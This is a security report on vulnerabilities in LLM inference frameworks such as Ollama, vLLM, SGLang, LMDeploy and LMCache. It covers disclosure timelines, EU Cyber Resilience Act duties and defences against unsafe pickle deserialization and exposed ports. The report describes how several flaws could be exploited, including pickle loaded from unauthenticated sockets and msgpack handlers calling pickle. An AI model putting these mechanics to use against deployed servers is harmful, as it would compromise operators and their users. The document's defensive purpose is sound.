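| March 2 | Cyera asked MITRE for a CVE | 28 |
| April 26 | With no result from MITRE, Cyera turned to Echo, another body that assigns CVEs | 83 |
| May 4 | Echo published the CVE record | 91 |
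| July 27 | The Go vulnerability database listed the flaw | 175 |

Sources disagree about when the fix came out. trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* says version 0.17.1 appeared on May 1, which can't be right. A download page, HagiCode's *ollama* (2026), dates the later version 0.17.4 to February 27. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, gives February 25 for 0.17.1, which fits the rest of the evidence. May 1 is the day on which Cyera says the CVE came out, so trackr.live may have confused the two events. (The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), has May 4 for the CVE.)

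Ollama's release notes for 0.17.1 didn't mention a security fix. Renovate's *fix(deps): update module github.com/ollama/ollama to v0.17.1 [security]* (2026), an automatically generated pull request, reproduces them as they stood on May 8. They list six changes, including support for another model family, better memory use and a new web search option, but none concerns the leak. An attacker who read the code could have learned more from the title of the public fix, which was about making sure a tensor's size was valid.

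On February 26, the day after the two sides agreed on the fix, Cyera warned Ollama that users wouldn't know the update was urgent. It suggested publishing an advisory through GitHub, which would be faster than going through MITRE. Ollama had asked Cyera to obtain the CVE. For about the next 67 days, users had no official notice that version 0.17.1 fixed a serious vulnerability.

A developer may reasonably fix a flaw without announcing it, hoping that most people will update before attackers learn what changed, and Ollama's desktop app downloads updates automatically. But servers often run versions that somebody else has packaged. The Ollama package for the FreeBSD operating system stayed at 0.15.1 until March 11, when yuri (2026), in *misc/ollama*, updated it to 0.17.7 with a commit message that didn't mention security. And in May, NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates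 because Ollama's updater had two unpatched flaws.

CISA's assessment in the CVE record listed no known attacks as of May 4, but Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. That estimate doesn't break out how many ran a vulnerable version. Cyera says Ollama listens on every network by default, while the CVE record lists the default address as 127.0.0.1, which matches Ollama's long-standing local default. Cyera may have been describing container installations.

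Another researcher, Jeremy Brown, used AI to find what looks like the same flaw. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes the same missing size check, use of `unsafe` and way of getting the data out. CERT/CC notified Ollama on February 9, a week after Cyera's report, but couldn't reach the company to coordinate. On April 22, CERT/CC published the flaw as CVE-2026-5757 and said no patch was available.

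Neither Cyera nor CERT/CC says that the two CVEs describe the same flaw. If they do, the patch had been out for eight weeks when CERT/CC told the public there was none, and a single reply from Ollama could have prevented that mistake. Users who relied on the Go database had to wait until late July for an entry. OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026), a copy of that entry, mentions only a possible crash, not the leak of private data.

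### LMDeploy and the first twelve hours

A clear public warning can also help attackers. LMDeploy, an inference framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a flaw where it loaded images from links without checking whether the links led to internal addresses. In vLLM, operators are responsible for preventing this.

Sysdig, a security company, reports in *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) that it set up a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks, shortly after GitHub listed the flaw in its main advisory database on April 21. Someone attacked the honeypot 12 hours and 31 minutes after the listing. Over eight minutes, the attacker used the flaw to look for cloud credentials and other services behind the server, and also tried one of LMDeploy's administrative functions.

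No exploit code was public at the time, but the advisory apparently gave attackers enough information to write their own. It named the affected file and setting and explained which check was missing.

The 12.5-hour figure depends on when counting starts. LMDeploy's developers published the advisory on their project page on April 18, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig leaves out this period because people can't easily search advisories on individual project pages. But an attacker could have been watching LMDeploy's page, and the decoy couldn't have recorded an attack made before it was set up. Sysdig's figure therefore shows how little time defenders can count on, but it doesn't establish when the first attack happened.

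The attack on a decoy server running LMDeploy, which had only 7,798 stars on GitHub, shows that being less popular than vLLM or Ollama isn't much protection. Even an operator who checked for updates once a week would have been too late to patch before the attack. However, a single attack on a decoy doesn't show how many real servers attackers broke into.

Publishing less detail might slow some attackers, but operators need to know whether a flaw affects their setup, and projects that have copied the code need to know which function to check. The details are often visible in the fix anyway. It is better to have the fixed version ready before publishing the advisory, and to tell users plainly to install it. LMDeploy's users could update to version 0.12.3, which rejected all the internal links that the attacker tried.

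### More reports than anyone can fix

AI makes flaws easier to find and exploit. Sysdig argues that a language model can now write an attack from a detailed advisory, though it doesn't show that the LMDeploy attacker did this. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's broader argument that AI agents can build working exploits from public clues and so weaken embargoes, the periods when developers keep a flaw secret while they fix it.

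If Madhavapeddy is right, vLLM's practice of fixing some flaws publicly and others privately will protect users less than it used to, because merging a private fix gives attackers a public clue to the flaw. Unannounced fixes like Ollama's become even riskier, because attackers can have a program read every commit, while most users read the release notes at most.

The two reports on Ollama also suggest that keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time than it seems to. Cyera and Brown may have found the same flaw and reported it within a week of each other. Others could have found it too, and they had no obligation to tell Ollama.

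Repairs haven't kept pace with discovery. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its AI has found in open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, meaning about 4% were fixed. Some reports were probably too recent to expect a repair, and the ledger covers far more than inference frameworks. Still, the low rate is consistent with vLLM's own shortage of people to make repairs.

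AI can also write patches, and the Ollama fix was small. But someone still has to confirm that a patch works, release it and warn users. Ollama took 23 days to reply to Cyera, and writing the size check faster wouldn't have shortened that delay much.

### Why few flaws lead to known attacks

Attackers don't exploit most published flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that the share they exploit has stayed near 1.4%, even as the number of published flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November. By this reasoning, developers can tolerate a backlog of thousands of minor flaws as long as they fix the few that matter.

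But if the percentage of flaws that are exploited holds steady, the number exploited still rises with the total. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would mean about 1,400 exploited ones, more than twice as many as the year before. The 1.4% figure also covers only attacks that somebody noticed.

vLLM's record seems better than average, since none of its 37 CVEs was in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws in June 2026. But at the average rate, one would expect only about half an exploited flaw among 37. The chance of finding none is:

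```text
(1 − 0.014)³⁷ ≈ 0.59
```

So a project with ordinary luck would have a clean record 59% of the time. The calculation treats the flaws as independent, and CISA's catalog isn't the same as VulnCheck's count, but the point doesn't depend on either. LMDeploy wasn't in the catalog either when Sysdig recorded the attack. Nine of vLLM's 37 flaws had public exploit code, which makes attacks easier, even if nobody has recorded one.

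The average is a poor guide to any particular flaw. Attackers prefer flaws they can reach over a network without logging in, such as the leak in Ollama and the open pickle sockets in other frameworks. An operator could sensibly wait for the next routine update to fix a rare local crash, but not to fix flaws like these.

### What the EU will require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, turns several of the six steps into legal duties. It applies to software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU, and it took effect in stages:

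| Date in the Act | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | Most other duties, including secure design and the rules for open-source stewards |

A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reporting rules also cover products already on the market.

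From December 2027, manufacturers must also ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, test and review their security regularly, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Without the testing duty, a company that never looked for flaws could truthfully say it knew of none.

An open-source steward is an organization, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Its duties are lighter than a manufacturer's. It must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, if it helps develop the software, report exploited flaws. The Act exempts stewards from fines and doesn't cover individuals who only contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for.

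The definitions suggest the following roles for the organizations behind these frameworks, though regulators could see some cases differently:

| Organization | Likely role |
|---|---|
| PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM | Steward |
| LMSYS, which hosts SGLang | Steward |
| Hugging Face, which supports llama.cpp | Steward, or manufacturer if it sells a product built on it |
| Ollama Inc. | Manufacturer if it uses the program to make money, for example through paid cloud models |
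| NVIDIA | Manufacturer where it supplies TensorRT-LLM as part of a commercial product |
| Companies that sell software containing any of these frameworks | Manufacturer |

The Act regulates products rather than online services, so it mostly doesn't cover a company that runs vLLM on its own machines and sells only the model's outputs. Many of the largest installations are probably outside the Act for this reason.

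If Ollama Inc. counts as a manufacturer, its silence over version 0.17.1 would be hard to defend under the 2027 rules. A manufacturer must publish information about a fixed flaw, including its severity, once the update is available. It may delay publication in justified cases, but only until users have had a chance to install the fix.

Companies that build products on vLLM or SGLang will have to check the components they use, report any flaws they find to the maintainers, and share any fixes they write. For vLLM, the fixes could be more useful than the reports.

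## Code checks that would catch these flaws

The EU's testing duty doesn't specify which tests developers must run. A project can do a lot to prevent unsafe deserialization by listing every loader that can run code, automatically blocking new uses, requiring a written reason for each exception, and tracing whether outside data can reach the remaining uses.

Developers still need these checks because the same flaw kept appearing after Oligo Security described it in November 2025. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) recorded it in KTransformers, which loaded pickles from a ZeroMQ socket open on every network interface. In September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) described a LightLLM server that passed the first message on an unauthenticated connection directly to `pickle.loads`.

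### Listing the loaders

A search for `pickle.loads` is a good start, but the list for a typical framework should also include:

- the other loading functions in pickle, and those in dill and cloudpickle, a related library that can store functions
- PyZMQ's `recv_pyobj()`
- `torch.load` with `weights_only` turned off, or not set in PyTorch versions before 2.6, where it was off by default
- functions that import Python code named in a model's configuration
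- chat templates that run without a sandbox

vLLM shows why model configurations belong on the list. A configuration can name a Python class for the program to download and use, and the `trust_remote_code` setting is supposed to let users refuse. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* explains that one vLLM configuration class ignored a refusal. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking model whose configuration pointed to a second repository, and vLLM would fetch and run the code there. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026) describes another flaw in how vLLM loads classes this way. Neither flaw involves pickle.

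### Blocking new uses automatically

Four common static-analysis tools can search for dangerous loaders, and they differ mainly in how much they understand about the code:

| Tool | How it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Flags imports and calls of pickle and dill | Has no rule for `recv_pyobj()` |
| Ruff | Runs similar rules very quickly, and can ban functions by name | The security rules are off by default |
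| Semgrep | Matches code patterns that the team writes | Finds only what someone thought to describe |
| CodeQL | Follows data through the program to a dangerous call | Has to know which inputs come from outsiders |

A short Semgrep rule can cover several loaders at once:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: loader-that-can-run-code
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Loading this data can run code. Use msgpack or record a reason.
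    pattern-either:
      - pattern: pickle.loads
      - pattern: dill.loads
      - pattern: $SOCKET.recv_pyobj(...)
      - pattern: torch.load(..., weights_only=False, ...)
```

The first two patterns have no parentheses so that they also match the line in PyZMQ's own code that passes `pickle.loads` to another function instead of calling it directly. `$SOCKET` stands for any object, since programmers give their sockets different names.

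A code-checking rule needs its own test, because a clean result may only mean that the rule isn't working. Trail of Bits' standard Semgrep rules, for example, found nothing in ExecuTorch even though the code contained an unsafe `pickle.loads`. A team can keep a small file of unsafe examples and fail the build if the rule stops flagging them.

### vLLM's check on pickle imports

vllm-omni, a sister project of vLLM for models that handle images, audio and video, has a script that shows how such a check works in practice. vLLM's developers wrote it to search each file it receives for lines that import pickle or cloudpickle. If it finds one, it prints the location and fails, unless the file is on a list of exceptions.

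A comment above the list begins "STOP AND READ" and points out that these modules have already caused multiple CVEs in vLLM. It suggests alternatives such as msgpack and tells developers to add a file only "if absolutely necessary and after careful security review".

The list's three exceptions are two test files and `group_coordinator.py`. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-568* (2026), the pickle report that vLLM's maintainers dispute concerned `GroupCoordinator.recv_object()`, so the `group_coordinator.py` exception probably covers similar code.

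The script is cheap and useful, but it has some gaps:

- It ignores dill, `recv_pyobj()` and `torch.load`. It would have missed SGLang's dill flaw and the original flaw in Llama Stack.
- It misses `import pickle, os` and `import os, pickle`, because it expects pickle to be the only module on the line.
- Once a file is on the list, developers can add more uses of pickle to it without any warning.

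By March 2026, the main vLLM repository no longer had a separate pickle script in its folder of automatic checks. A general script for forbidden imports had most likely taken over the pickle check. If so, it must exempt the message queue between machines, which still loaded pickles in June.

Checks can spread between projects just as flaws do. vLLM Ascend, which runs vLLM on Huawei's chips, adopted a forbidden-imports check to match the main project. These checks normally run on a developer's machine before each commit, but the developer can skip them with Git's `--no-verify` option, according to a comment in a fork of vLLM Ascend. The project therefore has to run them again on its own servers before merging the code.

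vllm-omni's list also gives no reasons for its exceptions. A later reviewer would learn much more from an entry like this invented one:

```text
file      distributed/message_queue.py
loads     descriptions of arrays
senders   the primary machine, over a private network
reason    two of the types have no msgpack conversion yet
owner     communications team, to review by March 2027
```

If someone later opens the queue to other senders, the entry becomes false, and a reviewer has a specific reason to object. The expiry date matters because a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

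### Tracing what outsiders can send

For each remaining loader, a reviewer traces the data back to find out who can supply it. This can be harder than checking which ports are open, as a 2026 flaw in LMDeploy shows.

When LMDeploy splits its work between machines, they send one another requests to free cache memory. The receiving code called `recv_pyobj()` and then checked the result's type. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* points out that this check ran too late, the same mistake as in line 6 of the invented worker process.

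The vulnerable machine connected outwards to get these messages, and the caller of an HTTP interface could choose which machine it connected to. An attacker could therefore name a machine they controlled, wait for LMDeploy to connect, and send back a malicious pickle. A reviewer might have missed this by assuming that strangers couldn't send messages over a connection the vulnerable machine had opened itself. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* scores the flaw at 9.3 and lists versions from 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0 as affected.

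AITER, a library for AMD's AI chips, had a similar problem. An attacker could supply a false connection record containing an address of their choice, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121*. The flaw was in `shm_broadcast.py`, which may be another copy, since vLLM's message-queue file has the same name. With a record of copied files, AITER's developers would have known where to look.

CodeQL can do some of this tracing automatically. Its standard rules treat ordinary web requests as outside data, but a team may have to configure it to treat ZeroMQ messages the same way. It would also have difficulty tracing LMDeploy's flaw, where the request supplied only an address and the dangerous bytes came later from somewhere else. A person should probably trace those cases by hand. SGLang had more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads`, which would take a few days to trace.

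### Choosing a replacement for pickle

The best replacement depends on what the program needs to send or store:

| Fix | Best use | Can loading the data run code? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | Requests and settings | No | False or malformed values |
| msgpack | The same, plus binary data | Only if the program adds an unsafe handler | Unsafe handlers for special types |
| safetensors | Model weights | No | Wrong sizes, or unsafe code elsewhere in the model's files |
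| `weights_only=True` | Older weight files | Not if the restriction works | Flaws in the restriction |
| Pickle with HMAC | Complex objects between trusted machines | Yes, if the sender has the key | A stolen key or a compromised machine |

LMDeploy's developers chose JSON. The new code checks each message against the expected structure and logs any that don't fit. A bad message can no longer run code or stop the receiving loop. HOL notes that ZeroMQ's authentication wouldn't have fixed the flaw by itself, because LMDeploy would have authenticated to whichever machine was named in the request.

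JSON is a poor choice for model weights because writing billions of numbers as text would take far too much space. Safetensors stores the weights as raw bytes after a short header that gives each array's name, type, shape and position. The format has no way to name a function for the loader to call. The loader still has to check the sizes in the header, or it could repeat the arithmetic errors that auditors found in ExecuTorch.

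vLLM adopted PyTorch's restrictive `weights_only` setting in version 0.7.0, after a report that malicious model files could run code. The flaw in that setting described earlier made the fix ineffective with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass* (2025) warned three months later. A team that relies on this setting has to control the PyTorch version as well as its own code.

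Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes another way to restrict pickle, a tool that permits only imports known to be safe. This is stronger than looking for dangerous imports, as some scanners do, because nobody could list every dangerous function in Python and its third-party packages. But it can reject a legitimate file that uses an import the tool doesn't recognize as safe, and Trail of Bits still recommends avoiding pickle.

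That advice is hard to apply to old models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says pickle "isn't going anywhere soon" and suggests, among other things, checking who signed a file. A valid signature shows where the file came from but not that it is safe.

### How LMCache brought pickle back through msgpack

LMCache is open-source software that stores and shares KV caches for servers such as vLLM. It had a flaw, CVE-2026-105192, that let an attacker run code with a single message. A reviewer could have missed it because LMCache used msgpack for messages between processes, which could suggest that pickle wasn't a concern.

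Msgpack lets programmers add types of their own. The sender marks some bytes with a type number, and the receiver passes them to a function the programmer has chosen for that number. In LMCache, it went like this:

1. The server received a msgpack message from an unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket.
2. The msgpack reader reached a value marked with LMCache's extension type.
3. LMCache passed the value's bytes to `pickle.loads`.
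4. Any code in the pickle ran before the server had checked what kind of message it was.

The msgpack reader worked as intended, and the danger came entirely from the function LMCache attached to it. A reviewer who sees msgpack should look for extension handlers and check what each one does. An import check would also have helped, because the file with the handler had to import pickle.

JFrog, a software security company, disclosed the flaw on October 7, 2026, when no fixed version existed, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). The flaw had been present since version 0.3.9, released a year earlier. On October 16, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed version 0.5.6 as the fix, so the fix must have come out within nine days of the disclosure.

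LMCache 0.5.6 removed pickle and accepts only a fixed set of message types. The developers also changed their example deployments to listen only on the local machine and stopped running the containers as root, the account with full control of a system. LMCache already listened locally by default, but its Kubernetes example had opened the port on every network interface.

Removing pickle may not have fixed every flaw in LMCache. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user opened six more reports, including one alleging that strangers could read cached data belonging to different customers. The maintainers hadn't confirmed any of the six at the time. If the report about cached data is right, a safe serialization format wouldn't prevent the problem, because the request would be valid.

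### What HMAC proves

Projects that keep pickle can at least use HMAC to refuse messages from strangers. It builds the code for each message with a hash function, which turns any input into a short, fixed-length result. For a message and a shared key K, it computes:

```text
code = H( (K ⊕ outer) ‖ H( (K ⊕ inner) ‖ message ) )
```

H is the hash function, often SHA-256. "Inner" and "outer" are fixed, public patterns, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ‖ joins strings end to end. The calculation hashes twice because, if it hashed the key and message only once with SHA-256 or a similar function, someone who saw the result could add text to the end of the message and compute a valid code for it without knowing the key.

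With SHA-256, an attacker who guesses the code has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right. The receiver's comparison of its own code with the sender's should take the same time however many bytes match, so that an attacker can't use small delays to work out the code byte by byte. Python provides `hmac.compare_digest` for this.

A valid message authentication code proves only that someone with the key created the message. To stop an attacker from replaying old messages, the sender must also include a counter or similar value in the signed part.

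If the key leaks, an attacker who can reach the socket can sign malicious pickles, so developers should choose carefully where to store it. Environment variables are convenient, but vLLM copies nearly all of them to other machines when it runs on Ray. Creating a new random key at each startup would limit how long a stolen key is useful.

If eight machines share one HMAC key, an attacker who takes over any of them can sign messages that the other seven will accept. In vLLM's old engine, HMAC would have stopped an attacker who impersonated the primary machine, but not one who controlled it. If the engine had used JSON, that attacker could still have sent false instructions, but loading them wouldn't have run code.

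HMAC takes little time for small messages. A processor that hashes 1 GB per second would need about two microseconds to sign a 2 KB message and two more to check it, but a 1 GB array would take a second at each end. A framework can sign the small messages and send large arrays another way, as vLLM already does, but the arrays then need other protection.

### Testing which ports open

For exposed interfaces, the equivalent of a loader list is an inventory of every port the program opens. vLLM's security guide contains most of what one would need for vLLM:

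| Listener | Where it listens by default |
|---|---|
| KV cache transfer | 127.0.0.1, port 14579 |
| Coordination of parallel copies of a model | 127.0.0.1, port 29500 |
| Optional gRPC service | The same address as the HTTP API |
| PyTorch's TCPStore | Every network interface |

An inventory in the documentation can be wrong about what the program does. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes such a case, CVE-2025-47277. vLLM let operators set a private address for transferring the KV cache and passed that address to PyTorch's TCPStore. But TCPStore used the address only for outgoing connections and listened on every interface. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM had to force TCPStore to listen on the private address.

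SGLang's message broker also ignored the address an operator set. In both cases, someone reading the code or the settings could reasonably have thought the port was private. A test that starts the server and looks at the real ports doesn't depend on anyone understanding this correctly:

1. Start the server with a small model and tell it to use a private address.
2. Wait until it is ready, then send a few ordinary requests, because some ports may open late.
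3. Ask the operating system which ports the server's processes are listening on, and at which addresses.
4. Compare the result with a list in the repository, and fail if anything is unexpected.
5. Try to connect from a second machine or container, to confirm what an outsider can reach.

For programs that pick a new port number each time they start, the list should specify the process and address but allow any port. A developer who adds a listener then has to edit the list in the same pull request, where a reviewer can see the change. The release gate suggested earlier could run the same test.

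Static analysis is a weak substitute here. Bandit's rule for programs that listen on every interface only flags strings that are exactly `0.0.0.0`, so it would miss both `tcp://*` and the `tcp://0.0.0.0:5600` in the invented worker process.

The test has to run with optional features switched on, because most of SGLang's flaws were in those features. Ten optional features give 1,024 combinations, too many to start one by one. Testing the default, each feature alone and every pair takes 56 runs, or under five hours of computer time at five minutes each, and the project could run them in parallel. Some features need several GPUs or machines, so testing them would cost more.

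A port test also can't show whether an expected port is safe. That needs a separate access test. For vLLM, the test could set an API key, then send a request without the key to every path on the server. It would fail if any path outside a short list of public paths accepted the request. This test would have flagged `/invocations`, and somebody would have had to decide whether to leave it open. It would also cover paths added by plugins, which vLLM warns can replace the built-in ones.

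The same test should send requests addressed to an unfamiliar hostname and check that the server refuses them. Ray's browser flaw, which scored 9.4 according to SC Media, worked against services that listened only on 127.0.0.1, so those services would have passed the port test.

Local-only defaults and an access check at the start of each connection have almost no effect on response speed. Their main drawback is some extra setup for operators who want to connect several machines.

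### How many flaws human reviewers find

Experiments suggest that people miss many security flaws even when they look for them. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers found about 2.3 each on average, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily better at finding them. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

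At that rate, one reviewer has about a one-in-three chance of finding a given flaw. Two reviewers would have a 56% chance if their results were independent (1 − (2/3)²). That is probably too optimistic for subtle flaws, since both reviewers are likely to miss the same ones. The rate could also be quite different for a socket that accepts pickled data, because the application was written in PHP and had ordinary web flaws.

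Ordinary reviewers aren't usually asked to look for security flaws. *Less is More* (Braz et al., 2022) tested whether asking helps, in an online experiment with 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist didn't significantly improve the result, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

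An eightfold rise in probability is possible only if the starting probability is 12.5% or less. If the figure refers to odds instead, as results from this kind of analysis often do, it could mean a rise from 20% to 67%. Either would be a big improvement from adding one sentence to a pull-request template. The effect might fade once reviewers have seen the sentence hundreds of times, so a project could show it only when a change adds a socket, a loader or a new API path.

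The results of the two experiments are fairly consistent. Edmundson and colleagues asked their developers to look for security flaws, but the developers still missed most of them. Asking developers to look for flaws is worthwhile, but it can't replace the automatic checks.

### AI reviewers and false alarms

AI reviewers can read every change, but in 2025 they produced many false alarms. Semgrep, the company behind the tool, tested two coding agents on 11 large open-source web applications in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025):

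| Agent and model | Real flaws found | False alarms, as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 46 | 86% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 21 | 82% |

A developer would have had to read about seven reports from Claude Code, or between five and six from Codex, for each real flaw. The results also varied between runs. In one case, the same prompt on the same code produced 3, then 6, then 11 findings.

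In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on a known use-after-free error in the Linux kernel. The two serious flaws in llama.cpp's server are also use-after-free errors. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the kernel error in eight of 100 runs and reported false errors in 28. Given about 12,000 lines, it found the error in one of 100 runs.

Those models are now well out of date. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) reports that Valkey, an open-source database, published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026. Three researchers independently reported the same use-after-free error within two weeks. Valkey's experience suggests that AI now finds such flaws much more easily, but it isn't a controlled test and gives no rate of false alarms.

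Even a good reviewer can produce mostly false alarms if serious flaws are rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,918 changes that vLLM merged in June 2026 contained a serious flaw. An AI reviewer that caught 80% of the flawed changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would give eight correct warnings and about 95 false ones. That is around five warnings per working day, which seems manageable for a project of vLLM's size if someone is assigned to read them.

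### The checks applied to twelve flaws

In the table below, "caught" means the check would probably have flagged the problem before release. Maintainers could still have approved the code, as vLLM's apparently did with its message queue. The marks are also a little too favorable, because a check is easier to design once the flaw is known.

The loader rule is the Semgrep rule above. The access test sends requests without a key or with an unfamiliar hostname. Fuzzing here means a fuzz test aimed at the part of the program that had the flaw. Most projects had no such test.

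| Flaw | Loader rule | Port test | Access test | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-50050, Llama Stack's socket | Caught | Uncertain | Missed | Missed |
| CVE-2025-30165, vLLM's message queue | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| CVE-2025-47277, vLLM's cache transfer | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| CVE-2026-3059, SGLang's broker | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| CVE-2026-7304, SGLang's logit processor | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
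| CVE-2026-76850, LMDeploy's peer messages | Caught | Missed | Uncertain | Missed |
| CVE-2026-105192, LMCache | Caught | Uncertain | Missed | Missed |
| CVE-2025-62593, Ray and the browser | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| CVE-2026-48746, vLLM's API key | Missed | Missed | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| CVE-2026-7482, Ollama's memory leak | Missed | Missed | Missed | Uncertain |
| CVE-2026-34159, llama.cpp's RPC server | Missed | Missed | Missed | Uncertain |
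| CVE-2026-7141, vLLM's reused cache | Missed | Missed | Missed | Only with GRIEF |

The loader rule catches seven of the 12 flaws, but a check on pickle imports alone would catch only four. The import check would miss the flaws in Llama Stack and LMDeploy, which used `recv_pyobj()`, and in SGLang's logit processor, which used dill. For LMCache, the result of the port test depends on whether the developers test the program's local default or their own Kubernetes example, which opened the port.

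The access test might have missed the bypass of vLLM's API key, because vLLM correctly refused ordinary requests without the key and only let an unusual one through. Rohlf's fuzz target found crashes in llama.cpp's RPC server but apparently not the flaw reviewed here, which may not have been in the code yet.

Human and AI reviewers aren't in the table because their results vary too much to predict for a single flaw. They do have the best chance with mistakes like Ollama's missing size check, which no rule about pickle or ports would find. They also take up more of people's time than most of the automatic checks, as these rough estimates show:

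| Check | Work to set up | Cost per change | Effect on serving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader rule | A day, plus sorting existing uses | Seconds | None |
| Tracing each loader | A few days for 20 uses | An hour or so when a use changes | None |
| Replacing pickle | Days or weeks for each component | Little | Small, and sometimes faster |
| HMAC | A few days | Little | Microseconds per small message |
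| Port test | About a week | Minutes for each configuration | None |
| Access test | A few days | Minutes | None |
| Fuzzing | Days for each target | Hours in the background | None |
| Asking reviewers to consider security | Minutes | Some extra reading | None |
| AI reviewer | Hours | Minutes, plus sorting false alarms | None |
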